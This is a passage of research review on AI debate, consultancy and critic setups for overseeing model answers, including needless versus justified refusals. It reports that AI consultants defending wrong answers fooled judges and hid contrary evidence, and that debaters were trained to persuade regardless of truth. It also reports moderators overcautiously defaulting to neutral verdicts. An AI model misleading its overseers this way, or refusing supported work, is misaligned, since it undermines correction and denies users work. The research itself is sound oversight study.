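Reading the arguments did not significantly change accuracy. Poor writing probably doesn't explain this, since the researchers gave the arguments for both right and wrong answers average ratings above 7 out of 10.

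In a survey after the pilot, 28 judges explained how they had decided when to abstain. Several had avoided abstaining because they did not like to seem indecisive, or because they thought the task was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. The researchers then told the judges that knowing when to abstain was key to the task and that nobody would be disqualified for abstaining often. This reassurance may therefore have contributed as much as the money to the rise in abstentions.

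Judges abstained more often under the stronger incentive, but they were not very selective about which questions they skipped. Among judges who read the arguments, abstentions rose by 14.9 percentage points, while correct answers fell by 7.5 points and wrong answers by 7.4. If the questions were equally hard under both schemes, about half of the extra abstentions replaced a correct answer, compared with about two thirds among judges who saw only quotations.

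The story was supposed to support one of the answers every time, so judges who abstained were reporting their own uncertainty after a short look at a long text, not a lack of support in the story. Abstention also counted as a failure when writers were paid, so a writer who defended a wrong answer earned the same $0.75 whether a judge chose that answer or abstained.

The following year, Michael and colleagues got a better result for debate with a stricter design, in which the judge never saw the story but could question the debaters. The 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges put more than half of their probability on the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a barely statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, accuracy was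 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, with no detectable difference.

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. The researchers reviewed the incorrect judgments and found that in 52% of the consultancy errors (about 13 of 25), the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. An opposing debater would have had a strong reason to quote that evidence. In debate, the most common problem, found in 46% of errors, was that the honest debater had not used the available evidence well.

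The 40% comes from a case where the story contained evidence for the other answer, which a good question from the judge might have brought out. The false endorsement rate *b* in the payoff model looks similar but applies to a different case. If a story supports neither answer, the consultant may have nothing to hide, and no question from the judge can elicit a quotation that settles the matter.

Judges' stated confidence also matched their actual accuracy more closely in debates between people than in consultancies, with an average gap of 0.11 compared with 0.17. But when judges were at least 95% confident in a debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

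This overconfidence lowered judges' scores under the logarithmic rule, which gives −1 for an immediate fifty-fifty. The average was −0.89 in human debate, −1.24 in human consultancy, −1.20 in debate between copies of GPT-4 and −1.16 in consultancy with GPT-4. The penalty for length accounts for at most about 0.2 of each average. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always reported exactly 74% would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty. In three of the four conditions, judges would have scored better on average by immediately reporting fifty-fifty, even though they picked the right side at least 74% of the time.

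### Debates between models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had more success with model debaters. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy without access to the story picked the most persuasive one. Twenty-one human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, and 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers. A model judge was right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time in the same three conditions.

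More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. As in the earlier experiment, the usual reason for a wrong verdict in consultancy was evidence the judge never saw, which contributed to 74% of the human judges' errors. Khan and colleagues explain that this is hard to fix because, when a consultant produces no contrary evidence, the judge cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. An overseer has the same problem when only one adviser is there to say that "the passages do not name the CEO".

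The human judges stated their confidence in steps of five percentage points from 5% to 95%, excluding 50%. During training, the researchers initially showed judges a score meant to reward honest probabilities. Many judges wrongly concluded that they should always be as confident as possible, so the researchers replaced the score with calibration exercises.

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, with models as judges. Three tasks hid an article from the judge, and the others relied on differences in ability. The judge had to reply with "1" or "2" and could not give a probability or abstain. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task. On the tasks with hidden articles, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than when guessing without the article, but every judge did best when it read the article itself. An overseer whose packet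 is short enough to read therefore has a reason to read it before arranging a debate. When nothing was hidden, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters, which the other model experiments had not done in their main comparisons. They rewarded copies of a small Llama 3 model for raising a GPT-4-Turbo judge's confidence in the side they argued. The judge picked a winner in each two-round debate and gave a confidence between 50% and 100%. During training, the judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by four percentage points, although the debaters' reward never depended on which answer was correct. The debaters also came to quote almost twice as many words in their speeches. Training consultants in the same way did not improve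 accuracy.

### How much of the gain comes from debate?

Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusted the consultant would score 50%. In practice, a developer would ask the model for the answer it thinks best. The researchers approximated this by keeping only the cases in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one the same model gave when asked directly. In those cases, a judge who always trusted the consultant would score 88% on the tasks with hidden articles, because the assigned answer was right that often.

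With this fairer baseline, consultancy produced more accurate verdicts overall than debate on the hidden-article tasks. Debate did better when the model had chosen the wrong answer. In those cases, judges of consultancies were much more likely to be misled, because they found the consultant about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. If a question has no supported answer and the adviser must still choose one, its choice is always unsupported. The cases in which the model chose wrongly are therefore the nearest available comparison, although in each of them a second debater was defending the correct answer.

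Arnesen and colleagues used two further baselines to separate the possible benefits of debate. In "ensembled" consultancy, the judge separately evaluates a consultant arguing for each answer, and the researchers average the results. In "double" consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' arguments together, but neither consultant sees the other's.

| Format | Judge sees both sides | Advisers can respond to each other | Accuracy |
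|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | No | No | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Separately | No | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Together | No | 75% |
| Debate | Together | Yes | 77% |

Hearing a case for each answer accounted for seven of the nine points separating single consultancy from debate. One-round debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, produced verdicts as accurate as two-round debates. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect when they cut three rounds to one, and extra rounds did not help model judges in Khan and colleagues' tests.

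This matters for justified refusals because a debater who says that the evidence does not settle the question has no decisive passage to quote and depends on rebuttal, which so far has the least experimental support of any part of debate. If the judge mostly compares the quotations on each side, the debater with something to quote has an advantage, even if the quotation proves little. These experiments do not rule out that rebuttal can work. With human debaters, a quarter of the errors that Michael and colleagues examined came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. The model debaters of 2023 and 2024 were also much weaker than current ones.

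### From stories to public controversies

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on questions where people already hold strong views, unlike earlier work that used obscure short stories, about which readers start with no opinion. It compared debate with consultancy for human judges who had different prior beliefs about COVID-19, and found that debate helped them assess claims. A language model and then the researchers filtered a set of expert-checked claims down to 121 difficult ones. In a further test, model judges assessed claims about the climate.

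The experts had checked each COVID-19 claim against scientific articles and determined whether it was true or false. The judges therefore never had to assess a claim that the research left open. Such claims are common in a developing field, and in a real controversy each side may benefit from treating an open question as settled.

The newest experiment also requires a choice. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives some model judges a prior belief and then has them read a debate between two opposing statements. These judges are "not allowed to refuse a response", a rule presumably meant to keep a model from declining to play someone with an unpopular opinion. The rule also prevents them from answering that neither debater has made a case. They may use only their assigned belief and the arguments in the debate, so if both arguments are worthless,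 they can decide only by the belief.

Other researchers have since moved to code and logic, with one model proposing a solution and another criticizing it.

### Did any question lack a supported answer?

No experiment described here deliberately included a question that the hidden text left unanswered. The table lists the answers judges could give in the five earlier experiments.

| Experiment | Judges | Possible verdicts | How researchers scored the verdicts | Main result |
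|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | 16 people | A, B or abstain, with degrees of confidence | Bonuses and deductions | No benefit from arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | People, mostly student debaters | Any split between A and B | Logarithm of the probability on the correct answer | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 people, several models | A or B; people could not enter 50% | Accuracy and calibration | People: debate 88%, consultancy 78% |
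| Kenton and colleagues | Four models | 1 or 2 | Accuracy | Debate better than assigned consultancy |
| Arnesen and colleagues | One fine-tuned model | A or B, with 50% to 100% confidence | Accuracy | Debate 77%, single consultancy 68% |

Khan and colleagues deliberately removed doubtful questions, keeping only those that every annotator who had read the story without a time limit answered correctly and called answerable and unambiguous. For the human experiments, they also discarded questions with options such as "none of the above". They recommend such filtering to prevent debates on topics that nobody can resolve. It is sensible when testing whether judges find the right answer, since an error in the answer key would look like an error by the judge. But it also removes many questions where a judge might have had reason to reject both sides.

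A few doubtful questions still got through. Michael and colleagues attributed 13% of the errors in human debate, apparently three of 24, partly to questions with false premises or plainly wrong official answers. After each debate, they asked the debaters how correct the official answer was. The debaters called it completely arguable 10% of the time and more wrong than right another 3%.

Judges could not earn credit for noticing that the story supported neither answer. The researchers had told them to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, and had explained how the questions were written. A judge who noticed the problem would have done best to guess what the writer had been thinking. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this would not carry over to ambiguous or mistaken questions from real users, which have no official answer.

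Kenton and colleagues found similar cases in tasks without a hidden text. They examined 12 wrong verdicts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited the assigned answer. In another, the judge needed outside information to decide correctly. A third verdict would have been useful here, because "the question is ambiguous" and "nobody has shown evidence for this" were both accurate responses.

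Arnesen and colleagues reproduce a debate that shows how the two-option format handles claims about missing support. The debaters disagree about whether a family is traveling as missionaries who want to colonize new planets or in the hope of making money. The first debater quotes a family member's plan to build a community and have many children. The second quotes a grandfather's remark about having made a hundred million dollars. In the second round, each debater says that the story does not mention the motive the other is arguing for. If both were right, the story would support neither answer, but the judge can only declare one debater the winner.

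Training on such debates could make the problem worse by reinforcing the habit of picking the better of two answers. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on human verdicts from the two previous experiments with QuALITY, so all of its examples assumed that one of the two debaters was right. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side, and the two rewards always added up to 1. If neither answer has any support, the debaters still split the full reward, and the one with the more convincing bad quotation gets more of it. Neither can gain by admitting that the story supports neither answer.

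### What does a probability near 50% mean?

Three of these experiments let judges express complete uncertainty, and a fifty-fifty verdict could be read as rejecting both answers. Similarly, Michael and colleagues hope that judges will report low confidence when a debate is confusing or impossible to decide, so that the method at least does not produce a confident mistake.

The difficulty is that a split between A and B describes only how the two compare. Suppose the format were used on questions that might have no supported answer. A judge thinks that the text supports A with probability *x*, supports B with probability *y*, and supports neither with probability *z*. If the judge has to divide 100% between A and B, the natural report for A is

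*x* / (*x* + *y*),

and *z* has disappeared. The table gives three examples.

| Supports A (*x*) | Supports B (*y*) | Supports neither (*z*) | Reported probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 50% |
| 9% | 1% | 90% | 90% |

The first judge is fairly sure the text contains an answer but doesn't know which one. The second is fairly sure it contains none. Both report the same probability, although the first should look for more quotations and the second should approve a refusal. The third judge also thinks the text probably supports neither answer, but reports 90% for A because B is even less plausible. An overseer who approved every answer with a reported probability above 75% would approve A.

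The third case would be common outside fiction. If the passages about P&G name no CEO and the options are Jon Moeller and the head of some other company, a judge who follows business news will put nearly all the probability on Moeller. Invented stories limit the effect of prior knowledge, and in 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's initial probability was between 45% and 55%. But a judge who starts near 50% and ends at 50% may have concluded that the evidence is evenly balanced, or may have learned nothing from the debate.

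Low confidence is also a poor sign that no answer has support. Khan and colleagues found that discarding human verdicts with less than 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%. The judges must therefore have been right on about 77% of the discarded questions. An overseer who took their doubts as evidence for a refusal would have approved many needless refusals, which raises *f* in the payoff model. The model judges, by contrast, were generally overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes remained more than 98% confident even though it changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places.

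Researchers could add the missing kind of question by taking a story that supports one of the answers, removing every passage that does so, and running the debate on both versions. If judges stayed near 50% on the altered stories and moved well away from it on the originals, their reported probabilities would help an overseer tell a justified refusal from a needless one. A probability of 50% could still mean either missing or conflicting evidence. Letting the judge report *z*, and letting a debater argue for it, would be more direct.

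Michael and colleagues mention a simpler rule as a fallback. The judge could decide for a debater only if that side had given positive proof of its answer, and if neither side had, the debate would end without a winner. The judge could then reject both answers, but would also reject some correct ones. Among the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, 26% involved a correct answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and 14% involved one that required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. In those cases, a judge who insisted on proof might have been right to withhold approval, even though the answer key would have counted that as a mistake.

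## Do several models arguing over the same evidence judge its sufficiency better than one?

In the debates over hidden stories, the debaters could show the judge passages it had not seen. When the judge and debaters all have the same short packet, the debaters can't add evidence and can only change how the judge reads the packet. That might still help, because a debater could point out a passage the judge overlooked or object that a quotation doesn't establish the claim.

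Pavlíček and colleagues tested this in their study of fact-checking roles. They gave identical packets of passages to a single judge, to a vote of five (the same judge reading the passages in five different orders), and to a "Tribunal" of several roles. Every procedure could decline to decide. Their smallest model had about 9 billion parameters (9B), and they compared it with larger open models, including one from the same family with 27 billion (27B).

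### How the Tribunal reaches a verdict

A hearing has five steps:

1. An Advocate and a Challenger separately read the claim and the packet. Each proposes findings, which consist of quotations and a relation: the quotations either support the claim or refute it.
2. A program looks up each quotation in the passage it cites and discards any that does not appear there word for word.
3. An Auditor reads the packet and the remaining quotations without knowing who proposed them or what they were meant to show. It decides whether they establish the claim, contradict it or do neither.
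4. The program admits a finding if the Auditor's reading matches the proposed relation and the finding passes some further rules.
5. The program derives the verdict. Admitted findings on one side give "supported" or "refuted", and findings on both sides give "conflicting". If it has admitted none, the Tribunal abstains.

The earlier quotation about Moeller at the detergent launch would pass the second step because it is real. The Auditor, which is not told that the quotation was meant to show who P&G's CEO is, should then find that it establishes neither side's position.

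The proposers oppose each other less than their names suggest. The Advocate is instructed to make the strongest complete case, and the Challenger to look for counterevidence and missing qualifications. But either may propose support or refutation, and neither replies to the other. No one argues that the packet is inconclusive, and the Tribunal abstains only because no finding has survived.

### Results with the evidence in the packet

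The test used 300 AVeriTeC claims. The dataset labels 105 of them as supported, 105 as refuted, 45 as lacking enough evidence and 45 as conflicting. Each full packet contained the annotators' questions and answers for the claim, mixed with similar-looking items written for other claims. Most packets had eight passages.

| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Decided verdicts | Share of decided verdicts that were correct | Correct on the 45 claims lacking evidence |
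|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 33 |
| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 212 | 77% | 33 |
| Tribunal, all 9B | 164 | 166 | 78% | 34 |
| 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 81% | 38 |
| Tribunal, all 27B | 156 | 153 | 79% | 35 |
| Tribunal, 9B with 27B Auditor | 153 | 149 | 79% | 35 |

"Decided" covers every verdict except "not enough information". The vote of five beat the single judge by 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 6.7). The 9B Tribunal, which processed about as much text as the vote, scored 7.3 points below the single judge.

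The Tribunal did worse than the 9B judge because it abstained more often. It abstained on 132 claims, while the judge answered "not enough information" on 93, yet the Tribunal was right on only one more of the 45 claims that lacked evidence. The judge had been right on 63 of the 132 claims where the Tribunal abstained.

The scoring is somewhat harsh on the Tribunal. Abstaining on a claim with conflicting evidence is a justified refusal as the term is used here, but the study counts it as an error. The Tribunal earns credit on such a claim only if the Auditor accepts findings on both sides, and only two of the study's 958 Tribunal verdicts were "conflicting". Some abstentions also came from the program's rules rather than from any model's reading of the evidence. Those rules blocked 6% to 15% of the proposed findings even though the Auditor agreed with the proposer.

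The researchers also combined the two procedures, using the Tribunal's verdict whenever it reached one and the judge's otherwise. The 9B combination got 195 claims right, one fewer than the vote.

### Why the larger judges scored lower

The 27B judge got 30 fewer claims right than the 9B judge. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model got 157 right, and a Nemotron model of similar size got only 99. When these judges reached a verdict, they usually assessed the evidence about as well as the 9B judge, but they reached one much less often.

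In one claim, two named men received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The packet describes the crime and the sentence but doesn't name anyone. The 9B judge called the missing names a minor gap and answered "supported", which matches the dataset's label. The 27B and Gemma judges answered "not enough information". Their answer is defensible because the instructions require evidence for the whole claim, so the study may be scoring a stricter standard of support as an error.

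The stricter standard also blocks many answers that an overseer should accept. Suppose an overseer approves a refusal whenever the judge returns "not enough information". On the claims lacking evidence, the approval rate *r* for justified refusals rises from 73% with the 9B judge to 84% with the 27B judge. On the 210 claims labelled supported or refuted, the approval rate *f* for needless refusals is at most 29% with the smaller judge and at least 33% with the larger one. (The published counts give only these limits, because they do not show how many refusals fell on conflicting claims.)

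Model size may not be the cause, because Pavlíček and colleagues developed the judge's prompt on the 9B model, compressed all the models to run on one machine, and switched off their step-by-step reasoning. Joren and colleagues found the opposite pattern in question answering, where large models tended to answer despite insufficient context and small ones sometimes abstained even when the context was sufficient.

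### Results with the evidence removed

The second packet for each claim was the same size but contained only items written for other claims. The researchers ran four of the procedures on these packets, and none of the four declined every time.

| Procedure | Decided with the evidence | Decided without it | Of those, matched the dataset's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 203 | 43 | 27 |
| 27B judge | 146 | 21 | 17 |
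| Tribunal, all 9B | 166 | 38 | 28 |
| Tribunal, 9B with 27B Auditor | 149 | 25 | 19 |

Most of the verdicts reached without the evidence match the label, but that does not make them supported, because the annotators chose each label from evidence that this packet no longer contains. The models were not just guessing, since their verdicts matched 63% to 81% of the labels, while calling every claim refuted would match 35%. A model may remember the facts from training or notice that a claim sounds implausible.

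Some of the verdicts may have had support, because the researchers picked the unrelated items for their similarity to the claim and do not guarantee that all of them are irrelevant to it. The 9B judge's 43 decided verdicts are therefore an upper limit on its unsupported ones. An overseer who checked them only against the labels would approve 27 of the 43 without learning whether any had support.

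A Tribunal needs a quotation to reach a decision, so it cannot rely on memory alone. When the evidence was missing, the Auditors admitted only 12% of proposed findings in the 9B Tribunal and 8% in the mixed one, compared with about half when it was present. The quotation requirement does not screen out quotations that are genuine but irrelevant. In the "React 365" case, which involved such a quotation, the 27B Auditor correctly judged that it established neither side, and both single judges also declined.

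Adding the 9B Tribunal to the 9B judge made the results worse. The number of claims decided without the evidence rose from 43 to 58, because a Tribunal's verdict can replace a judge's refusal, but its abstention doesn't change the judge's verdict. On the full packets, the same combination had looked like an improvement.

An overseer who approved an answer only on a "supported" verdict would have a low false endorsement rate *b* here, about 4% with either the 9B judge or the 9B Tribunal. The judge gave that verdict on 11 of the 300 reduced packets and the Tribunal on 13. But passages about other claims are an easy test. The 9B judge declined on 86% of these packets, compared with 73% of the claims whose own evidence was insufficient.

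### A moderator who avoids taking sides

The Tribunal's proposers never answer each other, so its results do not rule out a benefit from rebuttal. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested debates with rebuttal, using the DebateCV system. One model argues that a claim is true and another that it is false, and they respond to each other for up to three rounds. A moderator, which also has all the evidence, can stop the debate early and chooses one of AVeriTeC's four verdicts.

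The table shows accuracy on 500 claims with human-collected evidence. The single judge is the same model as the moderator, but it reads the evidence without a debate.

| Model | Single judge | Debate, untrained moderator | Debate, trained moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 78.8% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.8% | 74.6% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% | 66.6% | 83.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0% | 61.4% | 82.0% |

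All four models did worse as untrained moderators than as single judges. They often defaulted to "not enough evidence" or "conflicting" even when the evidence was decisive. He and colleagues suggest that the moderator avoids contradicting either debater. The debate format may also contribute, because one debater has to oppose every claim, however well supported, and two fluent arguments can make one-sided evidence look balanced.

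Longer debates ended in wrong verdicts more often. When the evidence came from a search system, the untrained Llama moderator was right on 69% of the claims it settled in one round and 31% of those that took three. The extra rounds may not have caused the errors, since the moderator presumably asked for them on harder claims.

To train the moderator, He and colleagues ran debates on 3,068 other claims. The untrained moderator got 936 wrong, and for each, GPT-4o explained how the debate could lead to the correct verdict. They then fine-tuned the moderator on all the debates, with the correct verdicts and the explanations. On the searched evidence, the Llama moderator's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 72.8%. Its rate of wrongly answering "not enough evidence" fell from 25.0% to 0.4%, and of wrongly answering "conflicting" from 6.3% to 1.1%.

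For an overseer, this reduces *f*, but it could also reduce *r*. A moderator that had learned never to give a neutral verdict would have a false-positive rate of zero on both neutral labels, and would lose little accuracy because few AVeriTeC claims carry those labels. The trained moderator still gave a neutral verdict on a claim that an Australian premier had sold water rights to China. Both debaters speculated from indirect evidence, and the moderator correctly answered that there was not enough evidence, whereas two single judges had called the claim refuted. One case cannot show how often the moderator still recognizes missing evidence. That requires its accuracy on all the neutral claims.

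### A panel compared with a different model

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, asked the simpler question of whether the evidence supports the claim. The panel was three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat with different instructions. A skeptic looked for missing or contrary evidence, an advocate looked for support, and a domain expert checked that the evidence covered every part of the claim. They judged separately, read one another's arguments and judged again. A fixed rule then combined their verdicts.

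The comparison covers six benchmarks. A claim counts as unsupported if the evidence refutes it or neither supports nor refutes it, so the results cover whether an answer should be approved or rejected, not whether a rejected answer was refuted or only lacked evidence.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, single judge → panel | Change in supported claims accepted (points) | Change in unsupported claims rejected (points) |
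|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 76.8% → 85.3% | +18.0 | −1.1 |
| Composed | 48.5% → 50.5% | +3.6 | +0.3 |
| RAGTruth | 63.8% → 65.8% | −6.7 | +10.7 |
| HaluEval | 82.4% → 82.9% | +2.4 | −1.3 |
| WiCE | 82.8% → 80.9% | −8.0 | +4.1 |
| SciFact | 81.3% → 76.9% | −7.1 | −1.7 |

The differences in accuracy between the panel and the single judge range from +8.5 to −4.4 points. Only the gains on VitaminC and Composed and the loss on SciFact are statistically clear. On RAGTruth and WiCE, the panel rejected more of both the supported and the unsupported claims, as a stricter threshold would. Each item in Composed joins four claims and counts as supported only if all four are. The single judge accepted 0.2% of the supported combinations and the panel 3.8%, so both would have blocked almost every supported answer.

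On VitaminC, the panel accepted far more supported claims than the single judge and rejected almost as many unsupported ones, so it seemed better at telling the two apart. But Ji says the comparison cannot isolate the effect of debate, because the single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini. When a reasoning model served as the single judge on VitaminC, the panel went from 8.5 points ahead to 1.3 points behind. A fair test would compare the panel with one GPT-5.5 Chat judge using the same evidence and settings.

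This problem affects the comparison between rounds less because the model stays the same. Ji measured how far each second-round argument was from the first round's content, using a model that converts similar texts into nearby vectors. The median distance was 0.068, where zero means no measurable difference, so most second-round arguments were close to something a panelist had already written. Some may still have contained a decisive point.

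Ji also had a program rewrite the panelists' instructions in search of better ones. The best version told the skeptic to treat missing support as grounds for rejection but not to reject valid paraphrases. It raised accuracy on 120 new examples from 53.3% to 59.2%. The panel had previously abstained on all seven corrected examples. The gain was not statistically significant after adjustment for the seven versions tried, and 49 examples stayed wrong under every version.

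### When the readers make the same mistakes

A second model is useful only if it makes different errors from the first. In Ji's panel, the advocate and the domain expert erred on largely the same examples, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.93 depending on the benchmark. The skeptic was more independent on some benchmarks, but its veto applied only when the vote split with no majority, so the other two outvoted it whenever they agreed.

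These panelists were copies of one model, so a natural remedy is to use models from different developers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. They decided whether one sentence establishes another, contradicts it or is neutral toward it, and "neutral" is close to insufficient evidence. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, their votes are worth about

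*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. With *k* = 9 and *φ* = 0.391, the result is 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. The panel got 72.0% right on the main dataset, and its best member alone got 71.8%.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and about half of their errors on those items were false reports of contradiction. The judges on a unanimous panel can therefore all mistake a lack of support for contradiction. Some of the agreement could reflect disputable labels, since Kohli deliberately included items on which human annotators disagreed.

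Pavlíček and colleagues also found that a different family did not guarantee different errors. They compared how often two judges were both right or both wrong, *c*, with the rate *e* expected if their errors were independent:

*κ* = (*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

An error-overlap score of zero means that two judges' errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a score of one means that their errors fall on exactly the same claims. The 27B judge and the Gemma judge scored 0.78. Each was right on slightly more than half of the claims, so by chance they would be right or wrong together about 50% of the time, but this happened about 89% of the time. The 9B and 27B judges, which are from the same family, scored only 0.52. Replacing the 27B Auditor with Gemma did not make the Tribunal's verdicts detectably more accurate or more independent.

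Discussion can also remove disagreement among the models. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models judge whether computer programs were correct, first alone and then after seeing one another's verdicts and reasons. In the 291 cases with usable replies throughout, one round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, but accuracy only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, the panel was wrong on 24 programs and split on 16 of those. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22 and unanimous on all of them.

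Persuasion explains little of the rise in unanimity. Asking each model to look again, without showing it any other verdict, produced about 80% of it. Shu tested code, where the answer is always "correct" or "incorrect", so the size of the effect may differ when models judge whether evidence is missing. But an overseer who treats disagreement as a reason to withhold approval should collect the votes before any discussion or second look.

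### What argument adds when nobody has new evidence

Whether or not the models argue, the quotation check prevents them from inventing passages, and a program can apply it without understanding the claim. But matching words cannot establish that a quotation is relevant, so the outcome still depends on whoever reads the quotations. Two hearings ended the same way on 85% to 95% of claims when they had the same Auditor, even with different proposers, but on only 72% to 75% when they had the same proposers and Auditors of different sizes. In DebateCV, replacing the debaters' model changed the trained moderator's accuracy by at most one point.

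A more cautious procedure decides less often whether or not the packet contains the evidence, while one that judges sufficiency better cuts decisions mainly on packets without it. Replacing the 9B judge with the 9B Tribunal removed 37 decisions with the evidence present and only five without it. With a 27B Auditor, the Tribunal decided 149 claims with the evidence and 25 without it, close to the 146 and 21 that the 27B model decided alone. The roles therefore added little to the 27B model's own judgment.

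DebateCV reports a more encouraging result for real discrimination. Its trained moderators scored 83.4% and 82.0% on the human-collected evidence, while the same models trained as single judges on the same claims scored 80.4% and 80.0%. Debate may therefore add two or three points when the judge has been trained to assess it. Since most of those claims had decisive evidence, the gain could come entirely from choosing better between "supported" and "refuted". Testing both kinds of trained judge on packets with and without the decisive evidence would show whether debate also helps them recognize when neither verdict has support.

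## Does a critic help a weaker judge reject an unsupported answer?

In DebateCV, one debater had to oppose every claim, however well the evidence supported it. A critic examines a single proposed answer and may agree with it, so the judge learns more from an objection. The critic also doesn't have to defend a rival answer. If a model names Jon Moeller as P&G's CEO based on passages about diapers, a critic can object that the passages contain no one's name. In a two-answer debate, the opponent would have to argue for some other executive.

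Researchers first used model critics to help people. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were harder to critique. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that critiques also helped people find flaws in model-written code. But the critics sometimes invented problems, so a judge could not accept their critiques without checking them.

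### Five pairings of critic and judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic also helps a weaker model that can see the whole task. A proposer wrote an answer, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer defended an answer it had chosen itself, rather than one assigned to it, without a critic.

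The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output for a new one. The main measure is macro-F1. For one verdict, such as "incorrect", F1 is

2*h* / (2*h* + *w* + *x*),

where *h* counts the times the judge rightly gives that verdict, *w* the times it wrongly gives it, and *x* the times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 74% of answers are correct, a judge who approves everything is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.42, because it never catches a wrong answer.

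The table compares debate with consultancy. The last two columns show the critic's own mistakes, calculated from the published counts.

| Critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge's false endorsements, share of all verdicts | Wrong answers the critic endorsed | Correct answers the critic rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 27% | 5% |
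| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 22% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 51% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 37% | 16% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges, while the changes for the other two are too small to distinguish from zero. The first judge's gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. The three judges that improved approved 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected hardly any additional correct ones, but they still approved between 22% and 47% of the wrong answers.

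Part of the improvement comes from comparing debate with a judge that has heard only the proposer's defense. The Opus judge falsely endorsed an answer in 16.0% of cases when it read only the answer, 27.7% after the proposer had defended it, and 18.5% after a debate. The critic therefore offset the effect of the proposer's defense but did not make this judge stricter than it had been alone. The critic's main benefit was that the judge stopped rejecting correct answers, which it had done in 21.0% of cases when reading alone. The Qwen and Gemini judges, however, made fewer false endorsements after a debate than when they read the answer alone.

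Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect. In the three pairings that improved, the judge's verdict after the critic's first message matched its verdict after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. More text alone was not enough, since adding a second consultant did not produce a reliable gain in either of the two pairings where the researchers tried it.

### When the judge can use the critic

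Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge reading alone. When they replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger model that served as critic, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The larger judge scored higher than the smaller one in consultancy, but about the same after a debate.

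The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of trusting them. One programming task asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program accepted any *s* from *n* to an upper limit, although the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without the critic, the judge traced the program on the sample inputs and approved it. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

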